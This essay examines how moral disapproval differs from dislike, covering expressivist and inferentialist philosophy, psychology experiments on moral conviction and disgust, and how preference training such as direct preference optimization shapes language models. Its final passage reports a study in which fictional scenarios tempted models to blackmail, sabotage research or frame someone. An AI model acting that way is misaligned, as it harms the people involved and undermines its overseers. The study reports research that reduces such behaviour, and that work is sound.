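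The view has the advantage of covering judgements that move nobody to act. A woman who thinks she ought to have gone to a different college cannot change that now, so it is hard to describe her judgement as a desire or a plan. But it may make her regret her choice and stop her from choosing her next job by the same bad reasoning. Similarly, Wendy cannot prevent a fabrication that has already happened, but her judgement about it still affects whom she trusts. Köhler admits that he has not yet explained in detail what it is for one state to organise and control others.

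In "Cognitivist Expressivism" (2006), Horgan and Timmons proposed an earlier view, that moral judgements are genuine beliefs that do not describe anything. Someone who believes that Dana has retracted the paper is committed to its being the case that she has. Someone who believes that Dana ought to retract it has a different kind of commitment, an "ought-commitment", towards the same state of affairs. Brown lists Horgan and Timmons among the expressivists who think that moral claims express beliefs in a substantial sense. In a thin sense, a belief is any state that people can sincerely express with an orderly declarative sentence, so "These olives are delicious" expresses a belief too.

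If moral judgements really are beliefs, it is much less surprising that people wonder about them and reason with them. But the idea of an ought-commitment does not by itself distinguish Wendy from Fay, who believes she ought to start looking for another job. Horgan and Timmons need to say what makes an ought-commitment moral.

### Wondering, hoping and doubting

People have many attitudes towards the wrongness of an act besides judging that it is wrong. Before Wendy made up her mind about the odd measurement, she wondered whether leaving it out was wrong. Dana may hope that fabricating data is not wrong, and her supervisor may fear that it is. In *The Problem of Other Attitudes*, Shiller describes non-cognitivists as trying to understand morality by saying what it is to judge an act wrong. They must then still explain all the other attitudes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats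 this difficulty and the embedding problem as forms of one deeper problem.

The obvious ways of explaining hoping or wondering whether an act is wrong in terms of disapproval fail. Hoping that an act is wrong is different from hoping that one will disapprove of it. A rival of Dana's may hope that what she did was wrong, because he wants her to deserve her disgrace, but also hope that he never comes to disapprove of it, because disapproving of people makes him miserable. Wondering whether an act is wrong is also different from trying to decide whether to disapprove of it, since a politician might try to decide that by asking whether disapproval would win him votes.

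A better answer starts with the belief that an act is wrong and explains the other attitudes by their relation to that belief. Someone who hopes that it will rain tends to be pleased when she comes to believe that it will and disappointed when she comes to believe that it won't. Hoping that an act is wrong can be related to believing that it is wrong in the same way. Wondering whether an act is wrong normally leads a person to look for considerations that bear on the question, and it ends when she comes to believe one answer or the other. The expressivist then needs no separate theory of moral hope or moral wondering.

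Köhler's thesis contains a version of this answer. He suggests that to entertain a thought is to simulate believing it, and he uses this to explain desires about moral matters. Someone who desires that pleasure be good for its own sake enjoys the thought that it is, and her attention keeps returning to it. The desire doesn't move her to act, because nothing she could do would make it true. Köhler compares her with someone who wants a long calculation to turn out correct.

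Other desires of this kind do seem to move people. A man who wants it to be permissible to eat meat may give money to research on growing meat in laboratories. Köhler thinks talk of this desire is shorthand for several states. The man believes that causing unnecessary pain is wrong and that eating meat causes it, and he wants eating meat not to cause it. This account fits the donor, but not a man who does nothing about farming and searches philosophy journals for an argument that animals do not matter. The explanation about enjoying a thought fits him better. Köhler does not go through every attitude, but says his critics should now produce one that his approach cannot handle.

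Disapproval can be strong or weak, but a moral judgement varies both in how confident the person is and in how serious she thinks the wrong is. Wendy may be certain that taking a pen from the office is slightly wrong, and only fairly confident that some experiment on animals is gravely wrong. A single scale of strength cannot represent both. If a moral judgement is a belief with a guiding role, the expressivist can explain Wendy's confidence by how far she relies on the judgement in her reasoning, and how wrong she thinks an act is by how much guilt or hostility the judgement supports.

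Wendy can also doubt a judgement she has already made. Blackburn explains such a doubt as the thought that some improvement in her outlook, such as better information or more sympathy, would lead her to give up the judgement. This describes her change of mind about the odd measurement well, but it is less helpful if she asks whether a conviction that would survive every improvement she can think of might still be mistaken. She seems to understand the question, and a cognitivist can explain it more easily than Blackburn can.

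Even the best account of attitudes such as hope and fear will not separate moral disapproval from dislike, because these attitudes are just as common outside morality. Greg, for example, may hope that a rival's graphs are ugly and fear that his own are.

### Reasoning without a special attitude

If reasoning matters so much to moral thought, philosophers might be able to explain moral language by reasoning alone, without identifying a special attitude. Moral inferentialists try to do this. They explain what a sentence means by the rules for using it in inference, and they think these rules create public commitments, which a speaker takes on whatever her state of mind.

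In Brown's example, a person thinks, "Repeating the gossip would gratuitously harm someone", and concludes, "I shall not repeat the gossip". She can openly endorse this way of reasoning by saying that it is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm. On this view, which comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom, moral words do for practical reasoning what "if" does for reasoning about facts. Since inferentialists already explain "if" by the commitments it creates, they expect no special trouble from the embedding problem. They also say that moral claims express ordinary beliefs, which would let them avoid the moral attitude problem.

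But people think acts are wrong as well as saying so, and Brown argues that inferentialists have no good account of their own of such thoughts. Among the accounts he considers, one is that moral judgements are beliefs in the thin sense, but this specifies only when a state counts as a belief, not what the state is. Inferentialists could also borrow a general theory of belief, such as the view that to believe something is to have a sentence stored in the right part of the mind. Brown points out that such theories assume that beliefs represent the world, which inferentialists deny of moral beliefs.

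Inferentialists could also say that to believe an act is wrong is to be disposed to assert sincerely that it is. Brown rejects this with examples like those of the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus. A head of department may say sincerely that it is wrong to take credit for other people's work, yet put his name on every paper without unease. He has deceived himself about what he believes. A woman who gave up meat years ago may not realise that she has long thought it wrong to eat animals until a friend asks why she stopped. Before then, she might not have been disposed to say so.

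These examples suggest that a person's moral beliefs affect what she does and feels as well as what she says. She feels guilty because she believes she has done wrong. She stops buying milk partly because she believes that if killing animals for food is wrong, then so is giving money to businesses that rely on it. Brown argues that if such beliefs guide action and feeling without representing moral facts, then inferentialists have arrived at the expressivist's account of moral belief.

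Brown concludes that inferentialists can no longer claim to have a simpler psychology than expressivists, not that inferentialism is false. Expressivists hold that thought explains language, and inferentialists may still hold that public language explains moral thought, or that neither comes first. Brown also argues that if inferentialists can describe beliefs that guide people and have the right logical relations, expressivists can use the same description to solve the embedding problem. He acknowledges that he has not supplied this description, so for now both sides rely on an account that nobody has completed.

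Inferentialists also face the moral attitude problem, because their rules for moral words mention attitudes. Brown quotes a version by Warren in which someone who says that people ought to do a certain thing licenses others to infer that she is committed to feeling guilty if she fails to do it, and perhaps to punishing people who fail. This rule connects the moral "ought" with blame, much as Gibbard's account does.

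Luca Incurvati and Julian Schlöder use a simpler pair of rules. As Brown reports them, anyone who expresses disapproval of an act may assert that it is wrong, and anyone who asserts that it is wrong may express disapproval of it. Their example of expressing disapproval is "Stealing? Boo!" But sports fans also boo, and Greg can boo Dana's graphs. Unless the rules apply only to moral disapproval, a fan who boos her losing team may assert that it has acted wrongly, and Greg may say the same of anyone who draws an ugly graph.

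## What experiments show about moral conviction, taste and disgust

Psychologists can study moral disapproval without first defining it, by asking people which of their attitudes are moral and looking for what those attitudes have in common. Luttrell and Togans (2021) give the example of two people who are both against eating meat, one because they think meat production is immoral and the other just because they dislike the taste. Both might tick "strongly against" on a questionnaire, so a researcher has to ask about something else to tell them apart.

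Studies like this can show which features usually accompany moral attitudes, but not that an attitude must have those features to be moral. Surgeons nearly always wash their hands before operating, but one who forgets is still a surgeon. The findings are most relevant to Björnsson and McPherson's claim that their five features tend to occur together.

### Asking people which of their attitudes are moral

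Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, review a large body of research in which participants give their position on an issue such as abortion, then rate, typically from one to five, how far their feelings about it are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". The researchers do not decide in advance which issues are moral, because people differ on this. One supporter of legal abortion may see it as a matter of right and wrong, while another may only want a safeguard against an unwanted pregnancy.

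The theory behind this research separates moral convictions from preferences and conventions. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* illustrates the difference with people who want marijuana to be legal. One has a preference: he enjoys using it and would not end a friendship over the question. Another follows convention and supports legalisation because many American states have already legalised the drug. Someone with a moral conviction finds the answer as plain as that two and two make four.

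The researchers also measure how strong an attitude is, for example by asking how important it is to the person and how certain she is of it. This lets them check whether a moral conviction is just a very strong preference. Skitka and colleagues report that moral conviction and attitude strength do not always go together, and that they sometimes predict opposite things. This suggests that Ira's irritation with Dana would not become moral disapproval just by getting stronger.

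An expressivist cannot use the questionnaire as a definition, since its questions mention morality. But researchers can use it to identify moral attitudes without assuming any of the proposed marks, and then check whether those attitudes have the marks. Skitka and colleagues reject questionnaires that count an attitude as moral partly because the person thinks it applies to everyone, since such questionnaires build in a link between morality and universality.

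### Agreement, objectivity and distance

Blackburn and Miller both connect moral disapproval with a demand that others share it. The psychologists G. Scott Morgan and Linda Skitka tested something close to this by asking people whether their positions on issues such as gun control and capital punishment were objectively true and applied everywhere. Across 21 issues in three studies, moral conviction correlated at 0.50 with perceived objectivity and 0.44 with perceived universality. The links remained when they controlled for attitude strength.

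These correlations are substantial for survey research, but a correlation of 0.50 means differences in conviction account for only a quarter of the differences in perceived objectivity. Many people must therefore have strong moral convictions that they don't regard as especially objective, or weaker ones that they do. Moss et al. (2025) cite a series of studies in which people treated some moral issues as objective and others as relative. Their answers also varied with how controversial the issue was and how much they thought people agreed about it. Someone who thinks the morality of abortion is relative still has a moral view about abortion, so belief in objectivity cannot be a requirement for having a moral view.

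Intolerance is closer to what Blackburn had in mind, since he described the demand as aversion to people who lack the attitude. Skitka and colleagues report that, in both the United States and China, people with stronger moral convictions about an issue prefer to keep their distance from those who disagree. In laboratory studies, participants sat further from someone they expected to meet if they thought that person disagreed with them on an issue they moralised. One study by Boris Bizumic and colleagues found no relationship between moral conviction and prejudice, but Skitka and colleagues reply that it ignored whether participants agreed with the people they were judging. That objection is fair, because nobody expects moral conviction to make people hostile to those who agree with them.

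Moral conviction may add only modestly to the distance people want from someone. *Moralized Rationality* measured how far about 570 participants saw relying on logic and evidence as a moral matter, and how much more distance they wanted from a person after learning that he was rational or irrational. Learning that he was irrational increased the distance wanted by 1.03 points among participants who moralised rationality much more than average, and by 0.66 points among those who moralised it much less than average. The effect of moralising on reactions to the two targets accounted for about two per cent of the variation in distance. Even people who saw little moral significance in rationality preferred to avoid someone irrational, so avoidance alone is not a sign of moral disapproval.

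Some of the hostility may also come from how people see themselves. *Now it's Personal* introduces a measure of "moral attachment", the degree to which a person has made moral beliefs part of who she is. Moral attachment strongly predicted distancing from people who disagree, and it predicted polarised responses to the Israel-Hamas war even after accounting for moral conviction. A football fan can make a team part of who she is in much the same way.

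This evidence supports the claim that two of Björnsson and McPherson's features, engagement and social hostility, usually accompany moral judgement. It does not support Blackburn's stronger suggestion that a person's attitude becomes a moral one when they become averse to those who disagree. The tolerant vegetarian could rate her view of meat as deeply moral and still want to sit next to a butcher. These studies also don't show how common people like the musical snob are. Researchers could look for them by selecting people who score high on intolerance and low on moral conviction, and then asking how the two attitudes differ.

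### Authority, obligation and guilt

According to Kauppinen, moral requirements have an authority that does not depend on what any official says. Psychologists have good evidence that people treat their moral convictions this way. *Moral and religious convictions* calls independence from authorities and peers the most robustly replicated effect in this field.

Skitka and colleagues measured people's trust in the United States Supreme Court before it upheld the power of states to allow physician-assisted suicide. After the ruling, moral conviction about assisted suicide predicted better than earlier trust in the court whether people thought the decision fair and accepted it. Another group of researchers replicated this with the court's ruling on same-sex marriage. To observe behaviour as well as opinions, Elizabeth Mullen and Janice Nadler lent participants a pen to fill in a questionnaire.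 More participants stole the pen after reading about a legal decision that went against their moral convictions than after reading about one that agreed with them.

Kauppinen also said that moral demands may silence other considerations. Skitka and a colleague found something similar when they asked people about the death of a criminal defendant. Participants who were convinced that he was guilty and had to be punished thought his death equally fair whether the state had executed him after a proper trial or a vigilante had killed him first. The fairness of the procedure affected only participants who were unsure of his guilt. In studies of a graduate assistants' strike and two other campus disputes, Morgan found that people's sense of obligation, rather than their belief that acting would make a difference, explained the link between their moral convictions and their intention to act.

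But independence from authority cannot be part of the definition of moral disapproval. The paper on moral and religious convictions argues that religious convictions differ from moral ones because they rest on the authority of scripture or religious leaders. That seems to imply that Alston's believer, who condemns an act solely because God forbids it, does not morally disapprove of it. If a researcher asked him, though, he would almost certainly call his view a moral one.

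The evidence about blame has a similar limit. People with stronger moral conviction about an issue tend to feel stronger emotions about it, including anger, and to expect to feel guilty if they fail to act. Several studies, one of which measured skin conductance, found these links even after controlling for attitude strength. The links fit Björnsson and McPherson's claim that a typical moral judge is *disposed* to be hostile. But Gibbard's claim is about whether the judge thinks anger and guilt are warranted, and measuring how angry someone feels does not test that. Researchers would have to ask people who condemn an act whether guilt for it makes sense. They would need to include people who, like Gilbert Harman, reject guilt in general.

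### How a preference becomes a value

The American psychologist Paul Rozin used the term "moralization" for the change from a non-moral attitude to a moral one. One of his examples was smoking, which many Americans came to see as a moral matter rather than a preference over the second half of the twentieth century.

Vegetarians offer a better test, because people with the same diet can have different reasons for it. In 1997 Rozin and colleagues compared people who avoided meat for moral reasons with people who avoided it for their health. The moral vegetarians found meat more disgusting, gave more reasons for avoiding it and avoided a wider range of animal foods. If Greg gave up meat because it looked ugly on the plate and Fay because she feared a heart attack, they would eat as Wendy does but might defend their diet differently. This comparison cannot show whether disgust made people moralise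 meat or moralising it made them disgusted.

Rozin suggested that an attitude can become moral through what he called moral piggybacking. For example, a woman who already thinks killing is wrong realises that eating meat depends on killing, and concludes that eating meat is wrong too. On this account, her new disapproval is moral because she reached it from a moral premise, much as Wendy reasons from the wrongness of fabrication to the wrongness of helping Dana. This explains how moral attitudes spread to new subjects, but it cannot fully explain what makes them moral, because it assumes that the woman's attitude to killing is already moral.

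Skitka and colleagues report mixed evidence for piggybacking and more consistent evidence that emotion leads people to moralise. In *Moralization Through Moral Shock* (2017), Wisneski and Skitka showed participants pictures of aborted fetuses, abused animals or other disgusting things, or harmless control pictures, to see whether they came to hold their views about abortion with more moral conviction. This design separates disgust at the issue itself from disgust at something irrelevant. Skitka and colleagues cite the study as evidence that emotions predict changes in moral conviction. They say several studies found this effect for emotions about the issue but not for beliefs about harm.

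The influence also runs the other way. In a study of an American presidential election, people who had strong moral convictions about the candidates early in the campaign later felt more enthusiasm or hostility towards them. They also came to expect more harm if the candidate they opposed won.

None of these experiments tests Kauppinen's proposal that moral disapproval characteristically comes from imagining an unbiased person's reaction, since the researchers did not measure whether participants considered anyone else's perspective. Some results suggest that people often moralise without being impartial. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Attitude Moralization Within Intergroup Contexts* (2025), how much people moralised an issue after a violation depended on whether they saw the group responsible as moral or immoral, even when the violation was the same. Anger, outrage, disgust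 and contempt explained the difference. Kauppinen can accept this, because his refined thesis requires people to take an impartial view only occasionally. But that makes the thesis hard to test, because a single biased judgement is not evidence against it.

### Hitting, spitting and whipping

In the 1970s the psychologists Elliot Turiel and Larry Nucci began a line of research that compares people's reactions to different violations. The method is to describe, for example, a child who hits another child and a child who breaks a rule about politeness, and then to ask about each of them:

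1. Is it all right to do this?
2. How bad is it?
3. Would it still be wrong if a teacher allowed it?
4. Would it be wrong in a place with different rules?

Eggers (2022) explains in *Are emotions necessary and sufficient for moral judgement* that people typically judge hitting to be more serious than a breach of convention, and wrong wherever it happens and whatever the teacher says. Judith Smetana and a colleague found that children can draw this distinction at 39 months. This is awkward for a theory on which young children make no moral judgements, and Kauppinen had to call them moralizers in training. The children's answers also fit the finding that adults treat their moral convictions as independent of authority.

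Many psychologists and philosophers then treated this pattern of answers as a test of whether a judgement is moral, but Shaun Nichols found that disgusting behaviour can produce the same pattern. He asked about a dinner guest who snorts, spits into his glass of water and then drinks from it. People tended to treat this as serious, and as wrong even if the host had said it was all right, although it harms nobody. Nichols concluded that people treat a rule this way when breaking it also provokes strong emotion. That is encouraging for expressivists, who want to explain moral judgement by attitudes. But most people would call the guest disgusting rather than immoral, so the test wrongly counts some judgements as moral.

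Daniel Kelly and colleagues showed in 2007 that the test can also exclude moral judgements. Earlier researchers had mostly asked about harms that children do to each other at school. Kelly and colleagues asked adults about harms such as an officer whipping a drunken sailor. Far more of the adults said this was acceptable on a ship three hundred years ago than on a modern one, and their answers about some harms depended on whether someone in authority had approved. A person who condemns whipping today but excuses it in the past, because everyone then accepted it, seems to be making a moral judgement both times, yet the test would count her answers as judgements about convention.

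Studies of emotionally impaired people give a further reason for caution. James Blair reported in 1995 that psychopaths did not distinguish moral from conventional violations on any of his three measures (permissibility, seriousness and dependence on authority). Some philosophers took this to show that psychopaths do not make real moral judgements. But in Blair's follow-up study, psychopaths did distinguish the two kinds by seriousness. In both studies, they tended to treat conventional violations as moral ones, not the reverse.

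Eggers also objects that the argument is incoherent or circular. Someone who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it is already making a moral judgement. If such answers count as moral when ordinary people give them, they should also count when psychopaths do. A researcher who uses the answers to prove that psychopaths make no moral judgements must first assume that psychopaths' answers are not moral. The task therefore measures how people's judgements vary, and an expressivist cannot use it to find out what makes those judgements moral.

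Two other patients, who had suffered damage to part of the frontal lobe in infancy, looked at social dilemmas purely from their own point of view. This is at best limited support for Kauppinen's emphasis on impartiality, because there were only two patients and they also had trouble planning and understanding social rules. The finding supports the view that moral judgement needs emotion no more than it supports the view that moral judgement needs those intellectual abilities.

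### Disgust that has nothing to do with the act

In 2005, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt seemed to find that a stray pang of disgust was enough to make someone judge an act wrong. If it is, there is little difference between moral disapproval and dislike. They told participants under hypnosis that they would feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a particular ordinary word. The participants then judged short stories more harshly if the stories contained their word. A few even condemned a student representative who had only tried to choose interesting topics for discussion.

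Other experimenters reported similar results with bad smells, dirty rooms and bitter drinks. But in 2015 Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the available experiments and found only a small effect of disgust, about a tenth of a standard deviation. When they allowed for journals' likely preference for publishing successful experiments, the effect disappeared. In 2020 Eric Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the bitter-drink experiment on 1,137 people in eleven samples, compared with 57 people in the original, and found no reliable effect.

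Disgust from an irrelevant source, such as a drink, has little or no effect on moral judgement. Disgust at the act itself may still contribute to condemning it, and the research on abortion pictures suggests that this kind of emotion can matter. The failed replications are therefore weak evidence against expressivism, but clearer evidence against Haidt's view that quick flashes of feeling produce most moral judgements.

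Even a large effect would not have shown that moral judgements consist of emotions because, as Eggers points out, emotions can also influence beliefs. Fear may make a passenger overestimate the chance of a plane crash, but her estimate is still a belief. The experimenters also took participants' answers to a question about wrongness, rather than their disgust, as their moral judgements. Jesse Prinz found that disgust increased condemnation of "unnatural" acts, while anger increased condemnation of crimes against people. If each emotion were itself a moral judgement, Prinz would have to explain why two such different states are both moral, and why disgust at spoiled milk is not.

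Haidt also claimed that people cling to moral judgements after they run out of reasons, a state he called moral dumbfounding. He and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception. Many called it wrong but said they could not explain why. Eggers doubts that they had run out of reasons. One student worried that a child might have disabilities, and when the interviewer insisted that pregnancy was impossible, answered that abstinence was the safest course. The student apparently thought that any risk was too great. Later studies by Edward Royzman and others suggest that true dumbfounding is rare. People's efforts to find reasons also support the idea that moral judgement normally involves engagement, since someone who dislikes olives feels no need to look for an argument against them.

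Some experiments have suggested that people give less weight to intentions when they judge disgusting acts than when they judge harmful ones, but the findings are inconsistent. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) is a preregistered replication designed to find out why. The difference may come from the stories used in the experiments, since the disgusting acts are often stranger than the harmful ones and affect only the person who does them. Or it may be real but smaller than researchers had thought. The answer matters for Kauppinen's view that disgust is moral only when it is a reaction to the quality of someone's will. If people condemn disgusting acts whatever the agent intended, he would have to say that many of those judgements are not moral.

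### Norms that one can justify to everyone

Sauer and Hindriks (2020), in *The Mark of the Moral*, accept that experiments have undermined the traditional test for moral norms, which is based on authority and universality. But they think psychologists were too quick to replace it with a test based on emotion. They propose that a norm is moral if and only if it is justifiable to everyone. A rule against hitting is moral because one can justify it even to people who would like to hit others. Most norms that rest on disgust or on loyalty to a particular group fail this condition but are not mere conventions either, so Sauer and Hindriks put them in a third domain, which they call ethics.

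The proposal deals well with the gang that hates informers, because the gang's members cannot justify their rule to the victims of their crimes. It also explains why the dinner guest who spits seems to break more than a convention but not a moral rule. Some recent survey evidence lends the proposal some support. *Values in Context* (2025) compares people's moral convictions with a popular list of supposedly moral values, including respect for authority. The list predicted which side of an issue people took better than it predicted whether they saw their position as moral. The researchers suggest that some of its values, such as authority, may be conventional rather than moral.

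To answer the moral attitude problem, however, the proposal needs a change, because Sauer and Hindriks classify norms and expressivists have to classify attitudes. A man may condemn gay relationships out of disgust and be unable to justify his rule to the people it restricts, but he is still making a moral judgement, even if a bad one. An expressivist could say instead that an attitude is moral if the person *takes* the norm behind it to be justifiable to everyone. The man's attitude then counts as moral if he thinks that anyone who considered the question properly would agree with him. Fay's does not, because she does not expect a stranger to care about her job.

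That version still has trouble with coordination rules. Everyone who uses the road has good reason to accept a rule about which side to drive on, and drivers know this, but the rule is a standard example of a convention. The account also relies on the word "justifiable". If that means *morally* justifiable, the account is circular. If it means only that everyone has some reason to accept the norm, a logician's norm against fallacies would count as a moral one.

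## What preference training puts into a language model

A language model that refuses to help a scientist invent data, and explains why she shouldn't, behaves in some ways like Wendy. Developers produce such behaviour partly by preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the answers that people or other models ranked higher. Philosophers can only speculate about how Wendy came to disapprove of fabrication, but developers can write down each step of a model's training. We can therefore check whether anything in the procedure distinguishes moral disapproval from dislike.

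### Pairs of answers

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word, or part of a word, is to come next in a text. It writes an answer by picking one word after another according to these probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly written by people, which leaves it able to produce many kinds of answer that the developers don't want. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half the population shares. A model should contain information about the misconception without asserting it half the time.

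The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has four steps:

1. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one.
3. From many such choices, the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a number that predicts what raters will pick.
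4. They adjust the language model to produce answers with higher numbers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

Suppose a prompt asks for twenty invented measurements, and one answer supplies them while the other refuses. If raters keep choosing refusals in cases like this, the reward model learns to score refusals higher, and the language model becomes more likely to refuse.

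In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the first answer's reward score minus the second's. A reward model that scores two answers 3 and 2 and one that scores them 103 and 102 therefore both predict that raters will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers still use it. For example, *Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to a chatbot. Researchers also continue to publish variants, such as *PORT* (2026). Other developers still use a separate model to score answers, as Anthropic does for its Claude models.

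### Rankings, scores and dispositions

Researchers use "preference" to mean a rater's ranking, a difference in reward scores, or a trained model's disposition to give one answer rather than another.

A ranking records which answer a rater picked, but not why. Suppose Dana's critics work as raters and see the two answers about invented measurements. Wendy picks the refusal because she thinks fabrication is wrong. Fay picks it because she is afraid of losing her job if the company gets into trouble, and Greg picks it because the other answer contains an ugly table. Their choices produce identical entries in the data. A rater can also be a program. In one of Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative ranked the answers.

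A reward score is a prediction about rankings, and it can be wrong. Researchers can also calculate reward scores when nobody has ranked anything. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) explain that, under mild conditions, any language model can be treated as the result of training any other on some reward. Researchers can recover that reward by comparing how likely the two models are to give each answer. A high score calculated this way does not imply that anybody approved of the answer.

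The trained model's disposition depends on its starting point as well as on the scores. Training penalizes the model for moving too far from that starting point, so an answer it almost never gave before training may remain rare even if its score is high. Of the three, only the disposition belongs to the trained model, so if preference training produces an attitude in the model, the attitude must involve this disposition.

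### One update, step by step

For a single pair of answers, direct preference optimization uses this formula, written here with slightly simplified symbols:

L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)])

- L is the loss, a number that training tries to make small. Developers average it over all the pairs.
- x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer that the rater chose, and y⁻ is the one the rater rejected.
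- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x.
- π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model, usually a copy of the model from before preference training, which stays fixed.
- log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of π divided by π₀ is called the log-ratio, and it is positive if training has made an answer more likely.
- β controls how closely the model stays to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues tested values from 0.05 to 5.
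- σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +4 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one. The model is then about 55 times as likely as the reference model to give the chosen answer, and about 400 times less likely to give the rejected one. The calculation goes as follows:

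1. Multiply each log-ratio by β, which gives 0.4 and −0.6. These are the reward scores implicit in the model.
2. Subtract the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's: 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1.0. This is the scaled margin.
3. Apply the logistic function: σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73.
4. Take the negative logarithm: −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. This is the loss.

The figure of 0.73 is the probability, according to the implicit scores, that a rater would pick the chosen answer, not the probability that the model will give it. If the reference model gave the chosen answer 1 per cent of the time and the rejected answer 40 per cent of the time, the model in training now gives the chosen answer about 55 per cent of the time and the rejected answer about 0.1 per cent of the time.

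The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss. This pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The strength of the push is proportional to 0.27, the probability of the opposite ranking under the current scores. If this moved the log-ratios to +4.5 and −6.5, the margin would rise to 1.1, the probability to about 0.75, and the loss would fall to about 0.29. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0, the probability is 0.5, and the push is almost twice as strong as in this example.

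However, an update that lowers the loss does not always make the chosen answer more likely. Log-ratios of −2 and −12 also give a margin of 1.0, although both answers have become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found that this happens often, especially if the two answers are similar. When they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" became more likely. In another experiment they trained a larger model to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. They prevented this by removing the pairs with the most similar answers, as measured from the model's internal representations. A model can therefore acquire a disposition quite unlike the one its raters' choices suggest.

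### The same figures for fabrication and for length

In the worked example, the chosen answer could be the refusal to invent measurements, and the rejected answer could be the one that supplies them. Or both answers could correctly explain how to calibrate an instrument, and the rater could have chosen the shorter one. The same log-ratios give the same results:

| | Refusing to fabricate data, over agreeing | A short answer, over a long one |
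|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio of chosen answer | +4 | +4 |
| Log-ratio of rejected answer | −6 | −6 |
| Scaled margin | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.31 |

In practice, two such different pairs would rarely have exactly the same log-ratios, and training on them would change the model in different ways. But the formula contains only probabilities and β, with no term for the answers' subject matter or the rater's reasons, so nothing in it marks one ranking as moral and the other as a matter of taste.

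Researchers use the method for many kinds of contrasts. Rafailov and colleagues used the same loss to make film reviews more positive, to improve summaries of forum posts, and to make a chatbot more helpful and less harmful. In an even simpler example, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) treats an angry and a neutral reply to the same question as a valid pair.

The contrast between short and long answers is also real. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model GPT-4, when used as a judge with a simple prompt, favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

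### Where a moral mark could come from

If preference training gives a model something like moral disapproval, the moral part must come from the content of the examples, the model's earlier training on human text, or how the disposition generalizes to new cases.

A single pair of answers gives a model very little evidence of why one was preferred. A refusal to invent measurements may also be shorter and more polite than the answer that supplies them, so a model could learn to favour brevity or politeness. Developers can reduce this ambiguity by varying the length and tone of refusals. Separating Wendy's reason from Fay's is harder, because fabricating data is usually both dishonest and risky. The examples would have to include frauds that nobody could ever discover.

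Language models learn much from earlier training that the pairs do not supply. Human text is full of praise, blame, excuses and arguments about right and wrong, and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) links the use of human concepts by default to the role of human text in Claude's training. Christian and colleagues found that earlier training also affects reward models. They examined ten leading reward models that other developers had built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love", lower. The same difference was present in the underlying language models before any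 preference training, and it appeared again when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Ranking single words is far from judging an act wrong, but these results show that a reward score reflects more than the raters' choices.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently models can generalize from the same training conversations. The researchers first trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, by a concern for affordability for one copy and by a liking for American things for the other. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the copies agreed about cheese but differed about almost everything else the researchers tested. The first favoured affordable art, transport and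 fashion, and the second endorsed more pro-American political opinions. The conversations were example answers rather than ranked pairs, but ranked pairs can also fit more than one reason for a preference.

### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can also give a model the reasons that a ranking leaves out. Anthropic has used Constitutional AI to train Claude models since 2023. In this method, according to Fortune (2026), the model uses written principles to criticise and revise its own answers, so training does not rely on human feedback alone. In OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) introduced a related method, which teaches models the text of written safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before they answer. They report that the method does not need people to write the reasoning or the answers.

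In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its earlier list of separate principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. The company argues that to apply broad principles to new situations, a model needs to understand why it should behave in a certain way. Claude uses the document to produce training material, including conversations, answers that fit the document's values, and rankings of possible answers. Developers could use such rankings in direct preference optimization without changing its formula, since y⁺ would be the answer that fits the principles better. The principles would affect which answer ranks higher, but the ranking would still not record the reason.

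Training documents and example answers can include reasons. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's current training as a combination of documents about the constitution, example answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. They tested whether including reasons helps by using fictional situations where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced the rate of such behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant instead advised users about ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the largest set of examples about resisting temptation.

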